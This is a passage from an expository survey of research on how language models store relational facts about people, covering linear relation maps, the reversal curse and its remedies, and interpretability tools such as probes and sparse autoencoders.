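| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Swapping W made little difference except for the largest cities. The constant determined which relation the formula computed, while W supplied information about the subject that was useful for both relations. This agrees with Christ and colleagues about W, but the complete formula could still separate two competing relations about half the time for the countries.

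Changing only b between relations would not work for crimes. If two relations share W, each word's score is one contribution from the subject plus one from the relation, the same kind of sum that failed for Berg and Lang's cities. The method works for capitals because b can favour capitals in general, and Canberra is not the largest city of some other country. Crimes don't divide into those people commit and those people report on. Berg reported on the same fraud that Lang committed, so a b that favours "fraud" for one relation does so for both people. To separate these relations, a model needs a different W for each, or a nonlinear step.

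### Predicting a map from the name alone

Rohweder and colleagues also asked whether they could predict a map's quality without using the relation. They gave OLMo-3-7B neutral prompts of the form "Miles Davis is known for" and used them to build a linear readout of what the model is ready to produce about a person, a country or another type of subject. They checked how high this readout ranked the model's answers for each of 28 relations.

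The ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the maps at 0.74, although the readout had no access to the relation or its answers. So relations seem to have good maps when the name alone already makes the answer likely. In free text, the model mentioned the country for 96% of cities but mentioned people's fathers only 11% of the time. The father relation also has one of the worst maps.

The correlation was weaker in the other six models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69, and for Qwen3 8B a simpler readout predicted faithfulness better. The correlation also did not hold when there were very few possible answers or very many. With only two options, a map can give the right gender for a first name even if nobody is known for the gender of their name.

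For people, this result strengthens the suspicion that a good map can rest on association. A court reporter is presumably known for the trials he covers, so a crime could rank high in such a readout before anyone asks whether he committed, reported on or judged it. The readout also showed confusion about who the person was. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a Brazilian rabbi, Henry Sobel. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the top word was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm named Thommessen works on whistleblowing. The surname seems to have outweighed the first name, so for Barry Sobel even a perfect map would have extracted an attribute of the rabbi.

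### Selecting an attribute by its relation

Even a simple network can do better than a sum. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved this for a single-layer transformer in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their construction, a subject's vector stores the answer for each relation in a separate block. A small MLP then lets through only the block for the relation being queried.

A simplified version with four numbers shows the trick. Suppose Berg reported on a fraud and was herself once convicted of theft:

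| Block | fraud | theft |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on | 1 | 0 |
| Convicted of | 0 | 1 |

When the question is what she reported on, the relation subtracts 1 from each number in the conviction block, which becomes (−1, 0). The MLP replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving (0, 0), and adds the two blocks to get (1, 0), which is fraud. When the question is what she was convicted of, the reporting block is removed instead, and the result is (0, 1), which is theft. A linear map cannot replace negative numbers with zero.

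This is close to Smolensky's scheme of binding fillers to roles, with relations as the roles. The length of the vectors must grow linearly with the number of relations, but only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether they would find this solution. Every possible answer was right for some subject under every relation, so adding up separate clues could not have worked. With vectors of 128 numbers, the models learned up to 16 relations perfectly, and a linear readout could recover each answer from the subject's vector. When the researchers altered the part of a vector that encoded one relation, the model's answer for that relation changed and its other answers mostly didn't. They also froze the trained model and gave the subjects vectors that encoded entirely new facts. The model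 answered many questions correctly without more training, so the MLP had learned how to select by relation rather than just storing a list of facts.

Vectors of 24 to 48 numbers were too short to keep the blocks from overlapping. In 78–84% of the resulting errors, the model gave the right subject's answer for a different relation, which would happen 0.37% of the time by chance. With 48 numbers, the model split its probability almost evenly between the right answer and the subject's other attributes.

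This kind of error has the same form as the one about Bernklau. It could occur even in a model that stores relations, if the stored facts are too crowded for the selection step to separate. But the comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has traced such an error in a chatbot to crowding. Real models also learn some facts from thousands of documents and others from a handful, while all the facts in this experiment were equally common.

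The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, to predict an attribute from the activation at the last token of a name. For facts about people, the probes scored 0.69 on a measure that averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, where a perfect score is 1. This suggests that the activation contains the information in roughly linear form. A failed LRE doesn't show that the information is missing, since the LRE is fitted to only eight examples and the probes learned from many more. But the probe results don't show that a model separates the attributes by relation or selects among them as the one-layer model does.

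More direct evidence of selection comes from questions whose answer depends on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined these in four open models and found that the date influenced the answer along two routes. In one, the date changed the activation at the last token of the subject, and the relation changed which attention heads read from that activation. In the other, the last token of the prompt drew on the date directly, and MLP blocks there turned it into a preference for the answer that fitted the date. For most questions, the models used both routes, and their effects added up. A model can therefore combine selection with addition, by adding the results of two processes that each already take the question into account.

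The relation is also easy to detect shortly before a model writes its answer. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, gave four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters a sentence with two names blanked out and had them fill in the blanks. Just before the second name, probes on the output of the attention heads could tell which of five relations the sentence expressed with about 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. When the probes could use only what the heads had taken from the earlier name, accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the information about the relation evidently came from the other words. This fits the early account, in which the model gets attributes from the name and the relation from the rest of the prompt.

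Because the sentence was in the prompt, these probes show that the models registered which relation it expressed. They don't show that the models had stored a fact under that relation. With 16 relations to choose from, accuracy also varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B's probe scored 99% for a star's constellation but only 40% for "part of". Relations were harder to identify when the pairs they connect tend to be related in other ways too. Popovič and Färber suggest that a model may represent several relations between the same pair in overlapping directions, though their evidence is correlational. If they are right, relations involving people in the news would be among the harder ones to identify, because a journalist may have reported on a trial, testified at it and later sued the defendant.

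## Facts that cannot be recalled in reverse

The recall experiments test whether a model can produce a fact about a person when given their name. Many questions instead give the fact and ask for the name, such as who stood trial for a fraud. Someone who reads that Paul Lang defrauded a widow can answer both "What did Lang do?" and "Who defrauded the widow?". A language model that learned the fact from sentences in one order often fails when the question requires the reverse order, which researchers call the reversal curse. Depending on its cause, this failure may or may not mean that the model only linked some words and never learned the relation.

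### Invented people and real celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They paired them at random, so nothing the model had learned before could help. Thirty people appeared only in sentences that put the name first, and thirty only in sentences that put the description first. Thirty more appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned round. The researchers wrote 30 wordings of each fact for each order it appeared in, fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on all of them, and asked about the first two groups in new wordings:

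| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something, because a question might make the right name more likely without making it the top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons. Training the smallest model on a larger dataset of 40,000 sentences didn't help either.

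They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent of a popular celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the researchers named the parent and asked for a child, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

Berglund and colleagues call this second result tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. The pairs all came from questions GPT-4 had answered, which favours the first direction. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, though Llama 1 models without chatbot training showed the same imbalance.

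Word counts alone would predict the opposite imbalance. Most pages that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer presumably do so because of her son, while few of the many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother. A system with only the conditional probabilities from the newspaper archive would therefore predict Cruise from Pfeiffer more reliably than Pfeiffer from Cruise. Word order better explains the observed imbalance, since an article about a celebrity usually names the celebrity before the parents.

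### The same facts in the prompt

The failure affects facts learned in training and mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put a sentence about an invented person into the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it correctly almost every time. Even the version with 350 million parameters scored 100% in one direction and 96.7% in the other.

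Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Using the same invented celebrities, they tested whether the model preferred the right name to three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero.

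The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues found that it preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the question was. This preference therefore explains part of the failure, and it would hide any weak link the model had from the description to the right person.

Gemini also did better on reversed comparisons between nonsense words when the original sentences were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller than for the celebrities. In these questions, a model that has read "femp are more dangerous than glon" should prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp".

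### What a reversed sentence adds to training

Fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial sentences differs a lot from learning from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines a setting closer to ordinary training, using influence functions on models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability for some output would change if a given text were added to its training data, without retraining the model.

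For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test the effect of order, the researchers invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured how various sentences influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after a description of his office. Reworded sentences had a strong influence as long as the name came last, but a much weaker one when it came first.

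The influence was also unchanged when the researchers deleted the office from the reversed sentence. The sentence evidently made the words "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general, without connecting them to the presidency. Translation showed a similar effect. When the model had to produce Mandarin after English, swapping the two languages in the training texts reduced the texts' influence, in one example from 0.116 to 0.030. Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

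Grosse and colleagues point out that influence functions are approximations that hold near the model's final weights. A model might still learn to reverse facts over a long training run in a way that this method can't detect.

### How newer models do

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of recent models. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for whatever comes second in the original passage, and a reverse question asks for whatever comes first. If the passage says that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig there. The researchers discarded any fact whose questions had more than one right answer.

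They also separated facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. A fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if the model can supply the missing piece after reading the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. GPT-5's results on encoded facts were:

| | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
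| With reasoning | about 95% | about 93% | 2 points |

(The second row adds the reported gains from reasoning, 12 and 19 points, to the first row.) Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. Recent models still show the imbalance, but it is far smaller than in 2023, when models almost always failed on reverse questions, and reasoning removes most of it. No comparable test of the frontier models of late 2026 seems to have been published.

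These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-3's score of zero. Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of every sentence about their invented people. Calderon and colleagues knew only the order in one Wikipedia passage, and the models had probably read many of the facts in the other order elsewhere. A small gap may mean that a model has learned to reverse facts, or only that its training text stated them in both orders.

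The gap disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

This goes further than the result requires. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model needs only the forward fact it has stored about Oasis to check whether the Boardwalk fits. Reasoning may help in the same way, because a model can write down several bands and check each one. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models optimised for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall directly, and at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. They take this as a sign that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored. Checking candidates would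 give the same pattern, since a model can only check them against facts it has stored.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

The training penalty explains most of this. For the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time", leaving out the division into tokens, it is

−log P(Daphne Barrington) − log P(directed | Daphne Barrington) − log P(the title | Daphne Barrington directed)

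The last term rewards the model for predicting the film from the director, but no term rewards the reverse, because the director's name comes first and the model has to predict it before reading the rest of the sentence. Berglund and colleagues describe the weight update as "myopic". Storing something about Barrington under the film as well could help with later questions that start from the film, but it would not reduce the penalty on this sentence.

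In principle, a model that has learned the first two probabilities below can work out the reverse:

P(name | film) = P(film | name) × P(name) / P(film)

To use this formula, the model would have to calculate how likely the film is given each name it could answer with. A model that answers immediately has no obvious way to do that for millions of names. With only four names, the calculation is easy, which fits the results on multiple-choice questions.

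Grosse and colleagues add an explanation based on layers. A model starts processing the words it has read in its lowest layers and settles the details of the next word in its highest layers. If Barrington comes first in a sentence, training mostly changes how the lower layers represent her. Answering a question with her name depends on the upper layers, which have different weights.

Two proofs show the same imbalance in much simpler networks. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved that training a one-layer transformer on "A is B" can bring the probability of B close to 1, while the probability of A in the reverse question never rises above chance. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a simplified model learns only who each woman's husband is, it gives every woman's name the same score when asked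 who Bob's wife is.

### One person with two representations

Wang and Sun (2025) showed in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that transformers can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions. They invented entities and six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of", and trained small transformers in the usual way, to predict the next item. For one set of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the model could learn which relations are opposites. For a second set, the data contained each fact in only one direction, and the researchers tested the model on the other.

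In the first version of the experiment, each entity was a single symbol with its own vector instead of a name, and the model chose its answer by comparing its output with these vectors. It reversed the facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 (depending on the number of layers and entities) on the rank-based measure that Ravfogel and colleagues used for their probes.

They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers. The facts and the opposite relations were the same as before, so neither the logic of reversal nor left-to-right prediction can fully explain the failure.

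Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The first is that the model may represent the same person inconsistently. When each entity is one symbol, the same vector represents Anna Berg whether she is the subject of a question or the answer to it. When she is identified by a name made of several tokens, the lower layers build a representation of her from the input tokens, and the upper layers form another to produce her name. Training does not force the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Berg as a subject may be unavailable when she should be the answer. This is essentially Grosse and colleagues' explanation, applied to a person.

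#### When two names overlap

The second cause, entanglement, matters for mistaken identity as well as reversal. A model computes its representation of a person from the name each time, using weights that other names also use, rather than storing each representation separately. Learning about one person can therefore change its representation of another.

Let a and b be the vectors that a layer produces for Anna Berg and Anna Borg. While it reads each name, the layer activates a set of hidden units, with strengths α for Berg and β for Borg. Each unit i contributes its own output vector vᵢ:

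a = Σ αᵢvᵢ

b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

Training can't change a directly. It changes the vectors vᵢ, and each of those receives a mixture of what would reduce the penalty for Berg and for Borg. Let gₐ and g_b be the gradients, which point in the directions that would increase the penalty, and let η be the size of the training step. Berg's vector then changes by

Δa = −η(α·α)gₐ − η(α·β)g_b

where α·β multiplies the two sets of activations unit by unit and adds up the results. The first term is the change that Berg's own sentences call for. The second comes from Borg, and it vanishes only if the two names activate entirely different units.

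Suppose there are three units, with α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1). Then α·α and β·β are both 2, and α·β is 1. If the model trains on a sentence that is only about Borg, gₐ is zero. Borg's vector changes by −2ηg_b and Berg's by −ηg_b, half as far in the same direction. If the sentence reported that Borg had committed fraud, Berg's representation would move towards fraud too. Later sentences about Berg could correct this, but there would be few of them if Berg rarely appears in the training text.

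The formula leaves out parts of a real layer, and the researchers present both causes as conjectures. Their experiments support both conjectures fairly well. They built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, which encourages one representation for both roles. The model could reverse many facts, but it did worse as more entities shared a first name or surname. Some of the deeper versions dropped to near zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps different names apart improved the results considerably.

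Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle and entanglement an additional one. The special design also worked only when each entity's position in the sentence was specified in advance. The experiments used small models and artificial names, and nobody has shown that a chatbot mixed up two real people in this way.

### Training the missing direction

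Most remedies train the model to predict the first entity from the second. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem because most facts appear rarely, so even the whole internet will contain many of them in only one order. Lampinen and colleagues instead had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Gemini then answered reversed questions about the celebrities roughly as well as when the facts were in its prompt.

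Another remedy is to have the model fill in hidden words. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found early evidence that the training objective matters. GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such training changes inside a model.

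They used two versions. BERT-Large simply filled in the hidden words. Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model from 2025, first read a sentence with some words hidden and then had to predict the full sentence. If the hidden part was Barrington's name, it had already read the film by the time it had to produce the name. Most facts appeared in both orders, and the tests used facts that had appeared in only one:

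| Dataset | BERT-style training | Left-to-right with hidden words | Never hiding the first entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(For the simple facts, the researchers trained small models from scratch.) For the results in the last column, the models still saw whole sentences with parts hidden, and BERT could read in both directions, but they never had to predict the first entity from the second. Reading in both directions therefore did not help without practice in that prediction.

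Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that a repaired model stores a fact once and uses it in both directions. They compared the model's internal state just before it answered a forward question with its state just before it answered the reverse question. The two states were far apart. A linear probe also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its own reverse or to certain other facts. For Gemma these included unrelated facts, and for BERT they were mainly facts about the same subject. These results suggest that the model stores the two directions separately, though the researchers note that a more complicated connection could exist.

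The two states would differ somewhat even if both drew on the same stored record, because one has to produce the film and the other the director. That difference is therefore weaker evidence that training has to supply each direction separately than the failure when the first entity is never hidden.

#### A theory of filling in blanks

Diffusion language models also learn by filling in hidden words, and they suffer less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that practice at filling blanks does not fully explain this. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is on its right. The reverse question puts B on the left, an order the model may never have seen.

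In a one-layer model, they show that the contribution of B to the score for A is a product:

contribution = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A as the answer, regardless of B's position. The attention weight α does depend on position, and it determines how much of that support reaches the blank. Training on examples with B on the right increases Y(A, B), and the model can then use the same value when B is on the left, provided that it still attends to B.

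Their experiments fit this account. One-layer diffusion models trained in a single order got between 34% and 56% of reversed items right, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model got none. Position also mattered, as predicted. With ten-token sequences, the score was 11.5% when position was mixed into the stored support, 43.1% with the usual position encoding, and 99.8% with a method that shifts attention only by a fixed amount for each distance. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, the probability of the right answer to reversed questions about parents and children also rose during training but stayed below that for forward questions.

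This account is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' two separate entries. The support that B gives to A and the support that A gives to B are different numbers, Y(A, B) and Y(B, A), and the model learns them from different blanks. It uses the same number for both word orders. If training never hides A, it never strengthens Y(A, B), and the model fails the reverse question.

#### Sentences that seem to say nothing

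Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called the Identity Bridge, which adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements contain no information about anyone's husband or wife. They work because gradient descent tends to find weights that are simple in a particular sense.

A table of two names shows the idea. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, and x is the link it would need for the reverse question:

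| Name in the question | Link to Alice | Link to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 |

In the simplified model, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values (a measure of how much it stretches in each of its main directions). Without the extra statements, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link never forms. The extra statements link each name to itself, which changes both zeros on the diagonal to 1. The norm is then about 2.24 if x is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training favours a table that includes the reverse link, although no training sentence stated it.

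The method worked partially in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 random pairs of husbands and wives and, separately, on 100 pairs of parents and children. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. But sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The researchers had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. This is still true by definition, but it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with Alice's name. The remedy is therefore closer to training in the reverse direction than the theory suggests.

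The model also learned a bad shortcut: copying the name in the question, so that it answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. With the plain identity statements, it did this about 60% of the time. Accuracy also fell with name length, from nearly 100% when each "name" was a single-token number to about 10% for three-token names. This agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that reversal fails once names have more than one part.

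### A relational fact that works in one direction

A construction from 2026 shows how a network could store a relational fact and still be unable to reverse it. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, needed a simple memory of triples for a theoretical analysis, so they designed an MLP by hand. For the triple (Jack, was born in, Boston), it uses three separate rows of weights:

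| Row | Responds to | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jack + was born in | Boston |
| 2 | Jack + Boston | was born in |
| 3 | Boston + was born in | Jack |

Each row adds 1 for every part of the question it matches, then squares the total. For "Jack was born in", the first row gets 2² = 4, while a row that matches only one part gets 1. If Jack works in New York, other rows store that fact, and the city where he works doesn't get mixed up with the city where he was born.

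Suppose we delete the third row for every fact. The network still gives Boston as Jack's birthplace and New York as his workplace, so it still distinguishes the relations, but it cannot produce a name when asked who was born in Boston. Huang and colleagues don't claim that language models use this design, but it shows that a fact can be relational without being reversible.

A two-way association, by contrast, can pass a reversal test when no other name competes, so GPT-3's zeros are evidence against that kind of association. The possibilities are easier to compare in a table:

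| What the weights hold | Gets the relation right in the trained order | Recalls in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way association | No | Yes |
| One-way association | No | No |
| Relational fact stored in one direction | Yes | No |
| Relational fact stored in both directions | Yes | Yes |

The reversal curse rules out the first and last rows for the facts it affects. It doesn't distinguish between the middle two, because both predict failure. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented people doesn't distinguish between them either, since each person had only one description and the model never had to choose between two relations. The low reverse scores of Zhang and colleagues' Narrative models are also consistent with both rows, so the evidence that those models learned only co-occurrence has to come from their other results.

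There is some evidence for the third row. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on varied biographies could distinguish a person's city of birth from their city of work. In a companion paper, which Berglund and colleagues discuss, they found that models trained from scratch on synthetic data failed completely at recalling facts in reverse. GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer the reverse of a statement in their prompt, which suggests that the models have no general difficulty with opposite relations. They lacked a way to retrieve the stored fact from its other end.

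Success in reverse is also a poor test of whether a model has learned a relation. In Jeon and colleagues' one-layer experiments, the items are pairs of letters with no relation between them, and reversal works through a link from B to A that ignores their order. Such a link alone could support "Berg sued Lang" as well as "Lang sued Berg". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how a model learns which relations can be reversed, or when reversing does harm. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini could sometimes reverse facts after plain fine-tuning if the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. They suggest that a model trained on "birds include eagles" might produce "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings, which would be association rather than deduction.

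A reverse question such as "Who reported on a fraud trial?" also has many correct answers, so a model can answer correctly without ever mentioning Berg. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding ambiguous questions. Because a parent may have more than one child, Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts, which reduced the problem.

The direction of recall matters to anyone who wants to know what information a model has about them. A byline usually stands above the article, so training on court reports rewards predicting the crimes from the reporter's name. Bernklau's question to Copilot ran in the same direction, though Copilot may have answered it from a web page. But a check that started from Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name would have suggested that GPT-4 had hardly any information about her family, yet GPT-4 named her when asked about her son. Staufer's test of 200 people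 also started from their names, so it would have missed any facts that a model can recall only in the opposite direction.

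## Whether interpretability can detect the difference

Asking a model questions is an unreliable way to find out what it has learned about a person, because its answers can change with the wording, the direction of the question and any filter around the model. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does in terms people can understand, often by examining its activations. A tool that could identify Anna Berg as the reporter and Paul Lang as the defendant directly from the activations would avoid these problems. Most existing tools detect something less specific, for example that the concepts "Berg" and "fraud" are both active.

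### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Suppose a model reads "Anna Berg reported that Paul Lang was accused of fraud", and a tool correctly lists the active concepts as Berg, Lang, reporting, accusation and fraud. Swapping the two names would not change the list. A longer court report might name a judge, a reporter, a defendant and a witness. The four names can be matched to those roles in 24 ways, all with the same list of concepts.

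Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies propositions and the system's attitude to them. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Lang committed fraud. The attitude matters because, in one of his examples, a system may either believe that a certain group is often denied loans or have that outcome as a goal. With people in the news, the danger is mistaking a thought for a belief. A model that reads "Lang denied that Berg had committed fraud" has to represent Berg committing fraud to understand the sentence, but it shouldn't conclude that Berg did.

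His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. An entry might be the goal of winning a chess game, or a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win it. He expects this to take decades.

Chalmers accepts that there may be a full description of the algorithm that predicts everything the system does. He thinks we would still need propositions, because people would struggle to follow that description and it wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did.

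Another objection Chalmers considers is more of a problem for beliefs about people. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If a model's training text covered only one of two women called Anna Berg, its representation of "Anna Berg" is presumably about her, but that depends on where the text came from, which the activations alone may not reveal. Chalmers suggests that a description can usually replace the term, as "the clear liquid around here" can replace "water". For Berg, the description could be "the court reporter of that name". That seems good enough in practice, but the tool would then need to get the relation in the description right.

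### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles in most philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about, which usually means whatever it correlates with. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on how it affects later processing and behaviour. He reports that few people think either is sufficient alone.

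Probes test whether a model's activations contain a piece of information, and activation patching tests whether the model uses it. To show that a model represents Berg as the reporter, researchers would want to find an internal state that correlates with her being the reporter and causes the model to treat her as the reporter.

A probe can score well without revealing much about the model, because a probe with enough parameters may memorise which names belong with which labels. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on the same activations but give each name a random label. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, it may be memorising. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. Dai and colleagues included random labels as a comparison when they fitted their grid of entities and relations.

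Random labels don't expose every shortcut. In real court reports, defendants' names often appear near words like "custody", and a probe could use those words and still have high selectivity. According to a project abstract from MATS, a research training programme, even linear probes can use spurious correlations, and a probe trained on a base model sometimes fails on a fine-tuned version partly because of a simple transformation of the activations. A probe's failure after an update therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

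A probe may also score highly just because one answer is more common than the other. Tang and colleagues trained probes on puzzles about objects in boxes to tell whether an object was in a particular box. They caution that their accuracy measure can be too high if the probes always answer "not present". If the objects are spread evenly across seven boxes, a probe that always gives this answer is right for six sevenths of them, or about 86%. The accuracy of nearly 90% for the box named in the question may therefore be less impressive than it sounds. The probes for the state of all the boxes did poorly in both Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller CodeLlama.

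Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The blogger jackransome, in *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, looked for the ordering IDs that track the order in which people appear in a prompt. In one part of Qwen3-14B's mechanism, probes found a tidy geometric pattern, but changing the activations along it showed that it wasn't causally relevant. A different method, which searches for directions that change the answer, then found another pattern that was causally relevant. The shape of that pattern depends on how many people the prompt mentions, which partly explains why the probes missed it. This is one person's experiment on one model.

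Chalmers's example of a probe that passes both tests comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to play the board game Othello. Probes could be used to determine from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board better. This is good evidence that the network represented the position. But a square can't hold two pieces at once or act on another square, so Othello lacks most of what makes court reports difficult.

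The game also tells researchers which propositions are true, which they need to know to train a probe and which is much harder to establish outside artificial settings. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use a simulated grid world in which they know exactly how hidden variables produce the text. They can therefore test whether a language model has learned those variables or only something that correlates with them, and they report robust evidence that it had learned the variables. For court reports, the equivalent would be an invented archive generated from a list of who reported on whom.

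### Features and graphs

Probes find only what researchers look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large dictionary of features, don't have this limitation. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the largest dictionary had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made Claude talk obsessively about the bridge. It also responded to other bridges, so even this feature was somewhat loosely linked to a single concept.

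Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to whole propositions, but rules out that every proposition has a feature. The number of possible propositions supports his view. Among 10,000 people there are almost 100 million possible facts of the form "X sued Y", three times as many as that dictionary had features, and suing is only one relation.

A dictionary could still contain a feature for the role, such as "person accused of a crime". If that feature were active on a token in a passage about Berg and Lang, it would show that the model had represented an accusation, but determining which of them was accused would take a further step. Giving each person a separate feature for each role runs into Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem with John, Mary, Bill and Sally, because a set of active features doesn't show which people belong to the same event. Chalmers suggests combining features with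 a way of detecting which concepts a model has bound together.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations at a model's middle layers into concepts. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a linear approximation for each and largely discards those that give poor results. They say this version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

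A tool that produces only concepts can provide evidence about roles if researchers choose the question well. Suppose the passage gives Berg's and Lang's home towns, and the question is where the accused lives. A model that answers in two steps must first identify the accused. If "Lang" appears in the middle layers before the name of his town, and "Berg" appears when the roles are reversed, the model has probably used the roles. A list of concepts from the passage alone could not show this.

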